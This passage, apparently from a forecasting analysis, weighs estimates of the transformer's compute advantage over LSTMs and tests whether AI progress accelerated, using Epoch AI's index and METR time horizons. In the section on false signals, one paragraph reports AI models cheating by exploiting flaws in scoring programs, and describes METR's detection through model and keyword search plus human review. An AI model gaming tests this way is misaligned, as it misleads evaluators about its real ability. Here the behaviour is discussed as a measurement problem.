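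For the 2017-style transformer, the ratio of exponents is 0.089/0.067, or about 1.33, so every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. The formula gives a gain of about 29 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 130 at 10¹⁹ and 1,400 at 1.3 × 10²², the compute level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues' own figure for that last budget is 1,309, close to the value from the rounded exponents. They split it into a factor of 352 for the transformer and a factor of 3.7 for a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and only a little into more data. In 2022 other researchers showed that model size and data should grow equally, a rule usually called Chinchilla scaling. The factor of 352 is for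 a model trained on the 2020 advice, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which rule many developers followed.

However, their LSTM curve assumes the best division of compute throughout. Comparing the two architectures on the same terms at this budget therefore gives about 1,300, and 352 is an estimate of what developers gained in practice before the correction.

### Why one estimate is 7 and another 352

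In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used past results instead of a controlled experiment. They collected scores for more than 400 language models on three standard text collections, mostly from about 200 published papers. They kept the 230 models with enough information on size, data and date, of which 103 were transformers and 127 were other models, mostly recurrent networks.

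They fitted one equation to all of these models. In it, loss depends on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the year of publication, and a transformer's loss is a fixed fraction of another model's when those three are equal. In the best fit, the transformer's loss is 4.6% lower. Loss in their equation falls so slowly with compute that other designs would need about 7.2 times as much compute to match a transformer (95% confidence interval: 3.3 to 45.7).

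In the March 2024 version, Ho and colleagues also estimated that all algorithmic advances over nine years together reduced the training compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. These gains multiply, so each one's share of the total has to be calculated with logarithms. With rounded figures, the transformer's share is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%, which equals nearly two years of progress at the average pace.

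Model size doesn't explain why Ho and colleagues got a lower number than Gundlach and colleagues. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 is for a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues get 352 at nearly the same budget. At 10²² FLOP, Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.6.

| Study | Compared with | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Seq2Seq (2014) | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 61 |
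| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT (2016) | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues | mixed older and newer designs | 10²² | 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | mixed older and newer designs | 10²⁵ | 7.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, loss of 5.3 | about 10¹⁵ | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, extrapolated | 1.3 × 10²² | 352 |

The main reason for the disagreement is the fixed fraction in Ho and colleagues' equation. It gives transformers and other designs the same exponents, so the gain can hardly change with the budget. If the true gain grows with the budget, the fit has to attribute the growth to something else, most likely the year of publication, because later models also used more compute. Some of the transformer's growing advantage would then be counted as general progress over time, and the transformer's share would look too small.

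Because exponents might differ between designs or change over time, Ho and colleagues tested versions of the equation that allowed for these possibilities. Those versions typically explained 88% to 91% of the variation in results not used for fitting, compared with about 91% for their preferred version. The historical data provide little evidence about which version is right.

Their comparison group also differs, since it includes state-space models and other designs besides LSTMs, some of them newer and stronger. That should lower the estimate somewhat, though probably not by a factor of 50. The choice of models may introduce other biases, because few papers before 2017 reported all of the equation's inputs.

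The transformer's share of total progress changes with its estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 by 2023, which is the product of 352 for the transformer, 3.7 for the correction to Kaplan and colleagues' rule and about 2.6 for everything else they counted. The transformer's share is log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%. Ho and colleagues' total is much larger, at 22,000. If the 6.5-fold difference between the totals came entirely from advances unrelated to the transformer, such as better training data, the transformer's share would fall to 59%.

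Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply from August 2026, accepts that most of the measured progress depends on scale but disputes the constant gain of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues credit to mixture-of-experts models. Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰, with the gain growing with compute in both. Using 7 instead of 2 would lower the transformer's share from 72% to 63%. But most question writers count mixture-of-experts models as transformers. For a question about transformer-derived architectures, adding the mixture-of-experts gain to the transformer's would therefore raise the share to 83%.

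### Extending the curves to budgets nobody has tried

The estimate of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues used about 40 tokens of training text per parameter, so by the 6ND rule their largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 65,000 times larger.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, whose largest run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP. To match a well-trained transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate assumes that the LSTM's curve stays straight as compute grows to more than 100 million times that of its largest run. Even the 29-fold gain seems to need some extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted curve reaches that loss only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Only the 7.9-fold gain appears to lie fully within the range of the experiments.

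The fits are tight. The confidence interval for the LSTM's exponent is ±0.001, and an error of that size would change the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by up to about 40%. A systematic error in the exponents would matter far more. Gundlach and colleagues narrowed and widened the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. Their total gain of 3,360 fell to 485 with the narrower gap and rose to 35,860 with the wider one.

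An error of 25% could easily occur, because the gap is only 0.026 and estimates for the transformer alone differ by more than that. Kaplan and colleagues reported a compute exponent of 0.050, Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093, and the Chinchilla researchers found 0.154. Much of this variation comes from differences in data, tokenization and the treatment of unavoidable loss. A forecaster therefore can't take the transformer's exponent from one paper and the LSTM's from another, and needs experiments that train both designs under the same conditions.

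A more basic objection is that architecture may not affect the exponent at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies that found little change in exponents across architectures, and one on speech recognition in which transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found that changes to the transformer can raise its exponent. Model growth had the largest effect. One of their models, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute, and the advantage increased with scale. This makes it more plausible that LSTMs and transformers have different exponents, but Chen, Vegesna and colleagues compared transformers only with other transformers.

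The translation results allow a rough check, at larger compute budgets, of Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer. At the compute where the transformer matched Seq2Seq, the curves imply a gain of about 55-fold, close to the 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown calculated. At the compute where it matched GNMT, the curves imply a gain of about 150-fold, but Hernandez and Brown calculated a 9-fold gain.

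Neither comparison is strict, because translation is a different task. Still, GNMT is the better example of what engineers could do with recurrent networks by 2016, and the transformer's advantage over it is much smaller than predicted. GNMT used attention, which probably explains part of the difference. If so, some of the gain credited to the transformer in the curves comes from attention in general, which researchers were already adding to LSTMs before 2017. Better engineering may explain the rest, in which case the LSTMs in the experiments could have been stronger.

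### Weak LSTMs and short texts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to give the LSTM a fair chance. For each design, they used short runs to test eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, then fitted a rule for the best rate at any size. In their tests, LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one. The older LSTM recipe they followed includes dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but their LSTM did better without it, reaching a loss of 5.9 compared with 6.5.

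Gundlach and colleagues left most other settings as they were in the older recipe, and one of these looks unfavourable to the LSTMs. When an LSTM makes a bad prediction, training traces the error back through earlier steps to work out what the network should have remembered. Here it went back only 32 tokens, whereas the transformers could learn from all 128, so training did little to directly teach the LSTMs to remember anything for longer. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little research on scaling LSTMs, and that thorough tuning at every size could improve the exponent. Researchers across the field have spent years tuning transformers in this way.

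The short sequences have the opposite effect. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data with 1,024 tokens of context. Compared with transformers that had the same number of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a text equally well but did worse on later tokens. Kaplan and colleagues did not calculate how much compute this difference would save. The average token in a 1,024-token sequence has about 512 others before it, compared with about 64 in the sequences that Gundlach and colleagues used. Their experiments therefore include few of the predictions where transformers should have the largest advantage. Ho and colleagues did not control for context length either, and they warn that tests on longer texts might show a larger gain.

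Kaplan and colleagues found that larger transformers' predictions improve faster over the course of a text, which might also explain why the exponents differ. If larger models get more of their improvement from distant tokens, and LSTMs make poor use of those tokens, the gap should widen as both designs grow. This explanation is a guess, and none of these studies tested it directly.

The shortened training signal makes the LSTM look worse than it should, while the short texts hide some of its weakness, and it is hard to say which bias is larger. An experiment could settle this by using texts of at least 1,024 tokens, carrying the training signal through the whole text, and tuning both designs equally at several sizes. The replies from 2026 don't include such an experiment. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also accepts that the transformer's advantage grows with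 scale, but it takes most of its evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

### Whether a growing gain counts as faster progress

The first of the three draft questions in the previous section asks whether the gain at least doubles when the LSTM's compute rises a hundredfold. As a function of the LSTM's compute, C_L, the gain grows as C_L^(1 − α_L/α_T). With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues found, it would grow 3.1-fold for the 2017-style transformer and 3.6-fold for the modern one, so the answer would be Yes. The answer would be No only if better tuning of the LSTM closed roughly two-fifths to half of the gap between the exponents. The GNMT comparison suggests that this could happen, although the other evidence points to at least some gap. If someone runs an eligible experiment, the probability of a Yes is perhaps 70%.

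A Yes would still not show that the field is speeding up by every measure. Gundlach and colleagues demonstrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute increases every year. The gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with an LSTM, but stays at 2 when the same models are compared with an ordinary transformer of the same kind.

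The third draft question, which tracks the overall pace of algorithmic progress, would therefore miss most of this effect. It compares each year's best methods with the next year's. Once both are transformers, their advantage over LSTMs cancels out, however large it has become.

The growth also depends on rising training compute. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought estimates a 21,400-fold total gain from 2017 to 2025 with the compute that developers actually used. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, mostly from the original switch to the transformer.

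## Testing whether progress in deep learning has sped up

A change in the rate of progress should show up in the performance of the best models whatever its cause, so a forecaster can look for one before asking whether the transformer contributed to it. The forecaster chooses a performance measure and a scale, fits a single trend, fits two trends that meet at a break, and checks whether the improvement in fit justifies the extra parameters. The forecaster then repeats the test with other start and end dates.

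The two most prominent series come from Epoch AI and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Both show faster progress since about 2024. The size of the speedup depends heavily on when the series starts, and neither series includes a model from before the transformer.

### Choosing a measure and a scale

A single benchmark is a poor measure of pace because its scores can't go above 100%. Suppose a model's score depends on the gap between its ability θ and the difficulty b of the test:

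score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

where s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Let s be 1, and let ability rise by one unit a year from three units below the difficulty. The yearly scores are then about 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress seems to speed up and then slow down, although ability grew at a constant rate throughout. Near the top, the test is saturated, meaning that even large improvements hardly change the score.

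The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by estimating models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties together. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, and to add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index based on nearly 40 benchmarks. Its scale is set by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

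*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish a task of that length.

The choice of scale can by itself make progress appear to accelerate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). From the first interval to the second, the pace rose twelvefold in minutes, from 29 a year to 348, but only about 1.5 times in doublings, from 2.1 a year to 3.2. METR uses doublings because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and steady exponential growth is a straight line on that scale.

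Epoch AI's index has no equally natural unit. A rise from 120 to 130 points may not represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150. Stretching the top of the scale would make the recent trend steeper without changing the order of the models. An acceleration in the index therefore depends partly on the formula that converts benchmark scores into ability.

### Fitting one line and then two

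For Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, researchers estimated scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. A single straight line through the records rises by about 10.9 points a year. The alternative allows a different slope on each side of a break at time t₀:

index = A + b₁·min(t − t₀, 0) + b₂·max(t − t₀, 0)

The two lines meet at t₀, so the formula allows a change of pace but no sudden jump. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.85 times the first, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

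Extra parameters always improve the fit, even if there was no real break. A standard way to allow for this is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better:

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

Here n is the number of records, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The single line has two parameters and an RSS of about 237, which gives an AIC of 48.8. The broken line has four parameters (a level, two slopes and a date) and an RSS of about 138, which gives 43.6. The difference of 5.2 favours the break by a factor of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a larger penalty, k·ln(n) instead of 2k, and reduces that factor to 5.7.

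Epoch AI then repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records. The model with a break scored better on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%.

This is decent evidence, though somewhat weaker than those factors suggest. Picking the best of 5,000 dates gives the broken line more freedom than one extra parameter would. A stricter test would generate artificial series from a single line with the same scatter, search each one for its best break, and count how often the fit improves as much as it did with the real data. The records also aren't independent, because each has to beat the last.

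The shape, date and size of the change are uncertain too. Epoch AI did not compare the break with a smooth exponential curve in this analysis. Its paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break. The 90% range for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024, and the range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

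### How the start date changes the answer

Epoch AI's full regression gives a speedup of less than twofold, but comparing only three well-known models gives a speedup of twelvefold. GPT-4 had an index score of 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo had 127.3 in April 2024, a rise of about 1.4 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November 2025, a rise of 16.6 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo.

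Both methods give about the same pace after April 2024, so the difference between them comes from the slow period. A refit of the 17 records reproduces Epoch AI's two slopes. The fitted trend is 120.5 on GPT-4's release date, which puts GPT-4 5.3 points above it. GPT-4 Turbo was 2.2 points below the trend on its own release date. The trend rose by about 8.9 points between the two dates, but comparing the two models directly misses 7.5 of those points because GPT-4 was above the trend and GPT-4 Turbo was below it.

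Starting the series at GPT-4 causes problems even with a proper regression. In the table, "two models" means comparing the line from the first model to GPT-4 Turbo with the line from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro. "All records" means a regression with the break fixed at 8 April 2024.

| First model in the series | Early pace, two models | Speed-up | Early pace, all records | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
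| Gopher, December 2021 | 9.9 points a year | 1.7 | 8.3 points a year | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4 | 12 | 2.7 | 6.1 |

If the series starts at GPT-4, only two records come before the break, so the early slope is little more than a line between them. Epoch AI writes that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. This is true of the direction of the change, since every row shows a speed-up, but the size of the speed-up more than triples from the top row to the bottom.

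The longer series includes scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI warns are highly uncertain because they are based on few benchmarks. The three largest errors in the fit (Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) all come before the break, and GPT-4's score has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. I would still use the longer series, because a few uncertain scores on both sides of the trend line are a better basis for the fit than one that happens to be well above it.

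### METR's time horizons

To estimate a horizon, METR gives a model a set of tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, for illustration, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

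In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the horizon's doubling time.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top figure for the new tasks still uses old estimates for models from before 2023. A doubling time of 197 days means horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year, while one of 89 days means they grow about 17-fold. But the series that starts in 2019 also includes the recent models, so the rows don't compare an earlier period with a later one.

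Much as in Epoch AI's index, the growth rate here depends on which version of GPT-4 is used as the starting point. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. A line from the March version to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days, while a line from the November version gives 116 days. The first estimate is longer because it includes the eight months between the two versions, when the horizon barely changed.

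Analysts also disagree about when the trend sped up. Epoch AI found that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum discussion, puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated pace much less than they affect the horizons themselves. METR usually averages the times of people who completed a task, which ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how this and other uncertainties affect the results. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or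 down without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that would make those tasks look shorter than they are. At 89 days per doubling, two years contain about 8.2 doublings. If the bias hid one more over that period, the true figure would be 9.2 and the doubling time about 79 days.

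For the strongest models, even the level of the time horizon is hard to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. With β = 1 again, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 67% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon on 80%. If all 31 long tasks took eight hours, the two models would differ by about four successes, so a few faulty tasks or lucky successes could double the measured horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned there that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

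### What the data from 2026 add

The index kept rising at about its post-2024 pace for most of 2026. Epoch AI's fitted line, if extended, reaches 166.5 points in early September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives it a score of 166. On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The extended line is at 169.5 on that date, so Fable 5.2 was at least 4.5 points above it.

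Whether this counts as a second acceleration depends on the end date. The index rose by about 15 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Astra, and by about 20 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5.2. One score above the trend line is weak evidence for a steeper slope. GPT-4 was 5.3 points above its trend line in 2023, but the record rose by less than one point over the next 11 months.

The growth of METR's published time horizons up to April 2026 does not show a further speed-up either. Poleg, who tracks them online, lists a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 across 26 models, almost the same as in January. This is weak evidence against an acceleration, because the strongest models were close to the limit of the task set.

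The best evidence for a second break is METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, which used the company's own version of the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current increase to the use of AI in research.

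A company can speed up without the field doing the same. In October 2025, Anthropic's best public model was about four points behind the record in Epoch AI's index, and a year later Anthropic held the record. Closing that gap is equivalent to about a quarter of a year's progress at the pace since 2024. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

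Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it, but argues that the internal models rule this out. If thezvi is right, a forecaster who relies on public data may notice an acceleration some months late.

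### A jump, a steeper slope, or neither

Epoch AI's broken line cannot represent a one-off gain, because its two halves must meet. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight shapes, including a straight line, a line with a break, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also included two separate lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all others. These two lines can differ in height as well as slope.

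Epoch AI tested how well each of these shapes predicted later models. The researchers fitted each shape to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. Their main criterion was the error over the next six months. An extra parameter helps in this test only if it improves predictions for models that were not used to fit the curve, so the test does not need a penalty for extra parameters, such as AIC's.

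They applied the test to the index, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off gain and also improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data support some acceleration but don't establish its form.

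WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on that kind of task. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a moderate change of pace.

The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have trained models most intensively. They also overlap. If the same kind of training raises scores on all three, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be.

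Training loss gives yet another date for the speed-up. In late 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models before the later stages of training that teach them to reason and follow instructions. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. By this measure, OpenAI's progress nearly stopped during the years when the index sped up. A change of tokenizer and the small amount of test text could have distorted the curve. Even so, a forecast question about loss and one about capabilities could resolve in opposite ways over the same period.

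Progress on real work may follow a third trend. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models complete inside the company with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but performance on real research is closer to what most people mean by progress than performance on automatically scored tasks.

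### False signals from the tests themselves

Changing the test can change the trend even if the models stay the same. METR's January 2026 update to its test added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 but rose by 55% and 11% for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

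Mixing versions of the task set can exaggerate the speedup. The pace since 2024 is 1.5 times the pace since 2023 on both the old tasks (165/109) and the new ones (131/89), but dividing the 165 days from the old announcement by the 89 from the new one gives 1.9. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so figures from January and April are not fully comparable either.

Epoch AI's index changes in similar ways. The July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) announced seven new benchmarks in the index, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the statistical method. So the comparison above between a line fitted to the December 2025 edition and scores from late 2026 is only approximate. A careful analyst would download one edition and refit everything to it.

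Saturation usually hides an acceleration, because the best models all score close to the maximum. Replacing the saturated test can then make steady progress look like an acceleration. If models improved steadily for two years but the old test captured only half of the improvement, switching to a better test would double the measured pace.

METR has started to replace its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Joining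 the old and new tasks in one trend requires results from models that have attempted both. Otherwise, differences between the tests will look like a change in the speed of progress.

Cheating can make progress look faster than it is if newer models do more of it. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the scoring program to get credit without doing the task. On the earlier curve with β = 1, a model whose true horizon is four hours succeeds on a third of eight-hour tasks. If it also cheats successfully on a quarter of the ones it would have failed, its measured success rate is 50%, and its horizon appears to be eight hours. At the pace since 2023, real progress would take over four months to produce that doubling. METR uses language models and keywords to search for such runs, has people review the suspicious ones, and corrects the scores. The remaining effect on the trend depends on what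 share of cheating these checks miss and whether that share is growing.

### Yearly rates of algorithmic progress

Better test scores can come from larger training budgets, so neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's horizons measures algorithmic progress directly. Estimates of how much training compute better algorithms save do measure it, and they can be converted to yearly rates. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold saving in image classification over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold saving in language modelling over nine years, or about 3-fold a year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published a newer estimate of about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year for "catch-up" progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model.

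| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Halvings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, language, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.6 (0 to 5.6) |
| Catch-up progress | 16- to 60-fold | 4 to 5.9 |

The table is not good evidence that progress has sped up. Its rows appear to show a dramatic acceleration from top to bottom, but they cover different fields, periods and kinds of performance. The range around the newer estimate by Ho and colleagues includes both their older figure and no progress at all.

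Catch-up progress should also be faster than progress at the frontier. Developers who want to match an existing model know that the goal is achievable, often know roughly how to reach it, and can train a small model on text generated by a stronger one. The first developers to reach that level had none of these advantages. A high catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence of how fast the best models will improve.

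Testing for acceleration requires using the same method to estimate a separate rate for each period. Ho and colleagues' first dataset was not sufficient to determine whether the exponents changed over time, and no series of yearly rates is currently precise enough to show whether algorithmic progress itself sped up in 2024.

### Finding a baseline from before 2017

The break in the index came almost seven years after the transformer. Transformers had long dominated language modelling by then, so the slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year both describe a field that already used them. If the transformer had doubled the pace of progress in 2018, both slopes would include the increase. The slope could also have changed in 2024 for another reason, such as the new training methods behind reasoning models, even if the transformer had no effect on the pace of progress.

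Extending the series backwards would not help much. METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and Epoch AI's analysis starts in December 2021 because only two usable models remained from 2019 and 2020. A recurrent network from 2016 would score near zero or at chance on most of today's benchmarks, so its scores would give almost no information about its ability.

Records of training compute go back further. For images, Hernandez and Brown's series runs from AlexNet in 2012 to 2019, before transformers became competitive at image classification. Over that period, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved 0.8 times a year, which is a reasonable estimate of the pace without transformers. A 50% faster pace would be 1.2 halvings a year, or a 2.3-fold annual fall in compute.

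The language data are thinner because there are gaps in the papers from before 2017. Removing the transformer's contribution from Ho and colleagues' total gain of 22,000, or 14.4 halvings, still gives a rough baseline. Their estimate for the transformer, a factor of 7.2, accounts for 2.8 halvings, which leaves 1.3 a year over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 352 accounts for 8.5 and leaves only 0.7 a year. Both rates include other advances from after 2017, so the pace from 2012 to 2017 may have been different.

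With this baseline, a Yes to the third draft question would require between 1.0 and 1.9 halvings a year in language modelling from 2027 to 2030. The December 2025 estimate of 2.6 exceeds even the higher figure, but its range starts at zero. Judges could settle the question more easily if someone collected the missing training details for language models from 2012 to 2017, because better measurements in 2030 cannot make up for a weak baseline.

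## Comparing the transformer with other explanations of progress

Deep learning would have advanced after 2017 even without the transformer, because developers were also buying more computing power, collecting more data and improving their training methods. It is unclear how much slower that progress would have been. The best evidence that the transformer had a large effect is that its predictions seem to improve faster with extra compute than those of LSTMs. However, several newer designs now match or beat transformers at equal compute, which is the best evidence against a large effect.

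### Dividing the credit between architecture and compute

Developers of leading language models have increased training compute about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Together, these increases would raise compute 5.2-fold a year, enough to explain all of the growth. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so it already includes the growing amount of training data, though not improvements in its quality.

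Gundlach and colleagues fitted loss curves that allow a rough comparison between this growth and the change of architecture. The table shows how far the loss is above their estimate of the unavoidable minimum at two budgets, one 10,000 times as large as the other.

| Design | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.88 | 1.56 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 2.30 | 1.01 |

With LSTMs, the extra compute lowers this loss by 46%. Switching to the transformer at the small budget lowers it by 20%, and doing both lowers it by 65%. On a logarithmic scale, the switch accounts for 22% of the total improvement if it comes before the growth in compute and 41% if it comes after. The shares differ because the transformer lowers the loss by a larger proportion at the larger budget. Part of the improvement therefore requires both changes, and neither order is the right one for dividing it. For growth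 from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is closer to the compute developers actually used, the transformer's share would be 37% to 53%, but those budgets are far larger than any in the experiments.

If compute grows fivefold a year, the same curves imply that the loss above the minimum falls by about 13% a year with transformers and 10% with LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, progress is about a third faster with transformers, provided that the exponents really differ and compute budgets keep growing.

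### Whether other designs would have attracted the same compute

This comparison assumes that developers would have bought just as much compute for LSTMs, which is doubtful. An LSTM must process each text in sequence and then trace errors back through it before adjusting its parameters. Suppose each step in either direction takes at least 20 microseconds and training needs a million adjustments. Training then takes at least about four days with texts of 8,192 tokens and two months with texts of 131,072 tokens, however many chips the developer buys. A transformer has no such minimum tied to the length of the text.

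Weaker models would also have attracted less money. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those totals include the cost of running models for customers, who might have paid less for what an LSTM could do. If the transformer caused some of the growth in spending, the shares above understate its contribution.

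Developers were already scaling up recurrent networks before the transformer. Google's GNMT of 2016 took 3.5 times as much training compute as Seq2Seq had two years earlier. Researchers also had the main ingredients of an alternative to the transformer. They had added attention to recurrent translation systems by 2015, and *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces recurrent networks that train in parallel back to 2017. Even without the transformer, someone would probably have found a design within a few years that used chips well. But most of the recurrent designs that compete today date from 2020 or later, and many borrow from attention, so the delay could have been substantial.

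### One design in many fields

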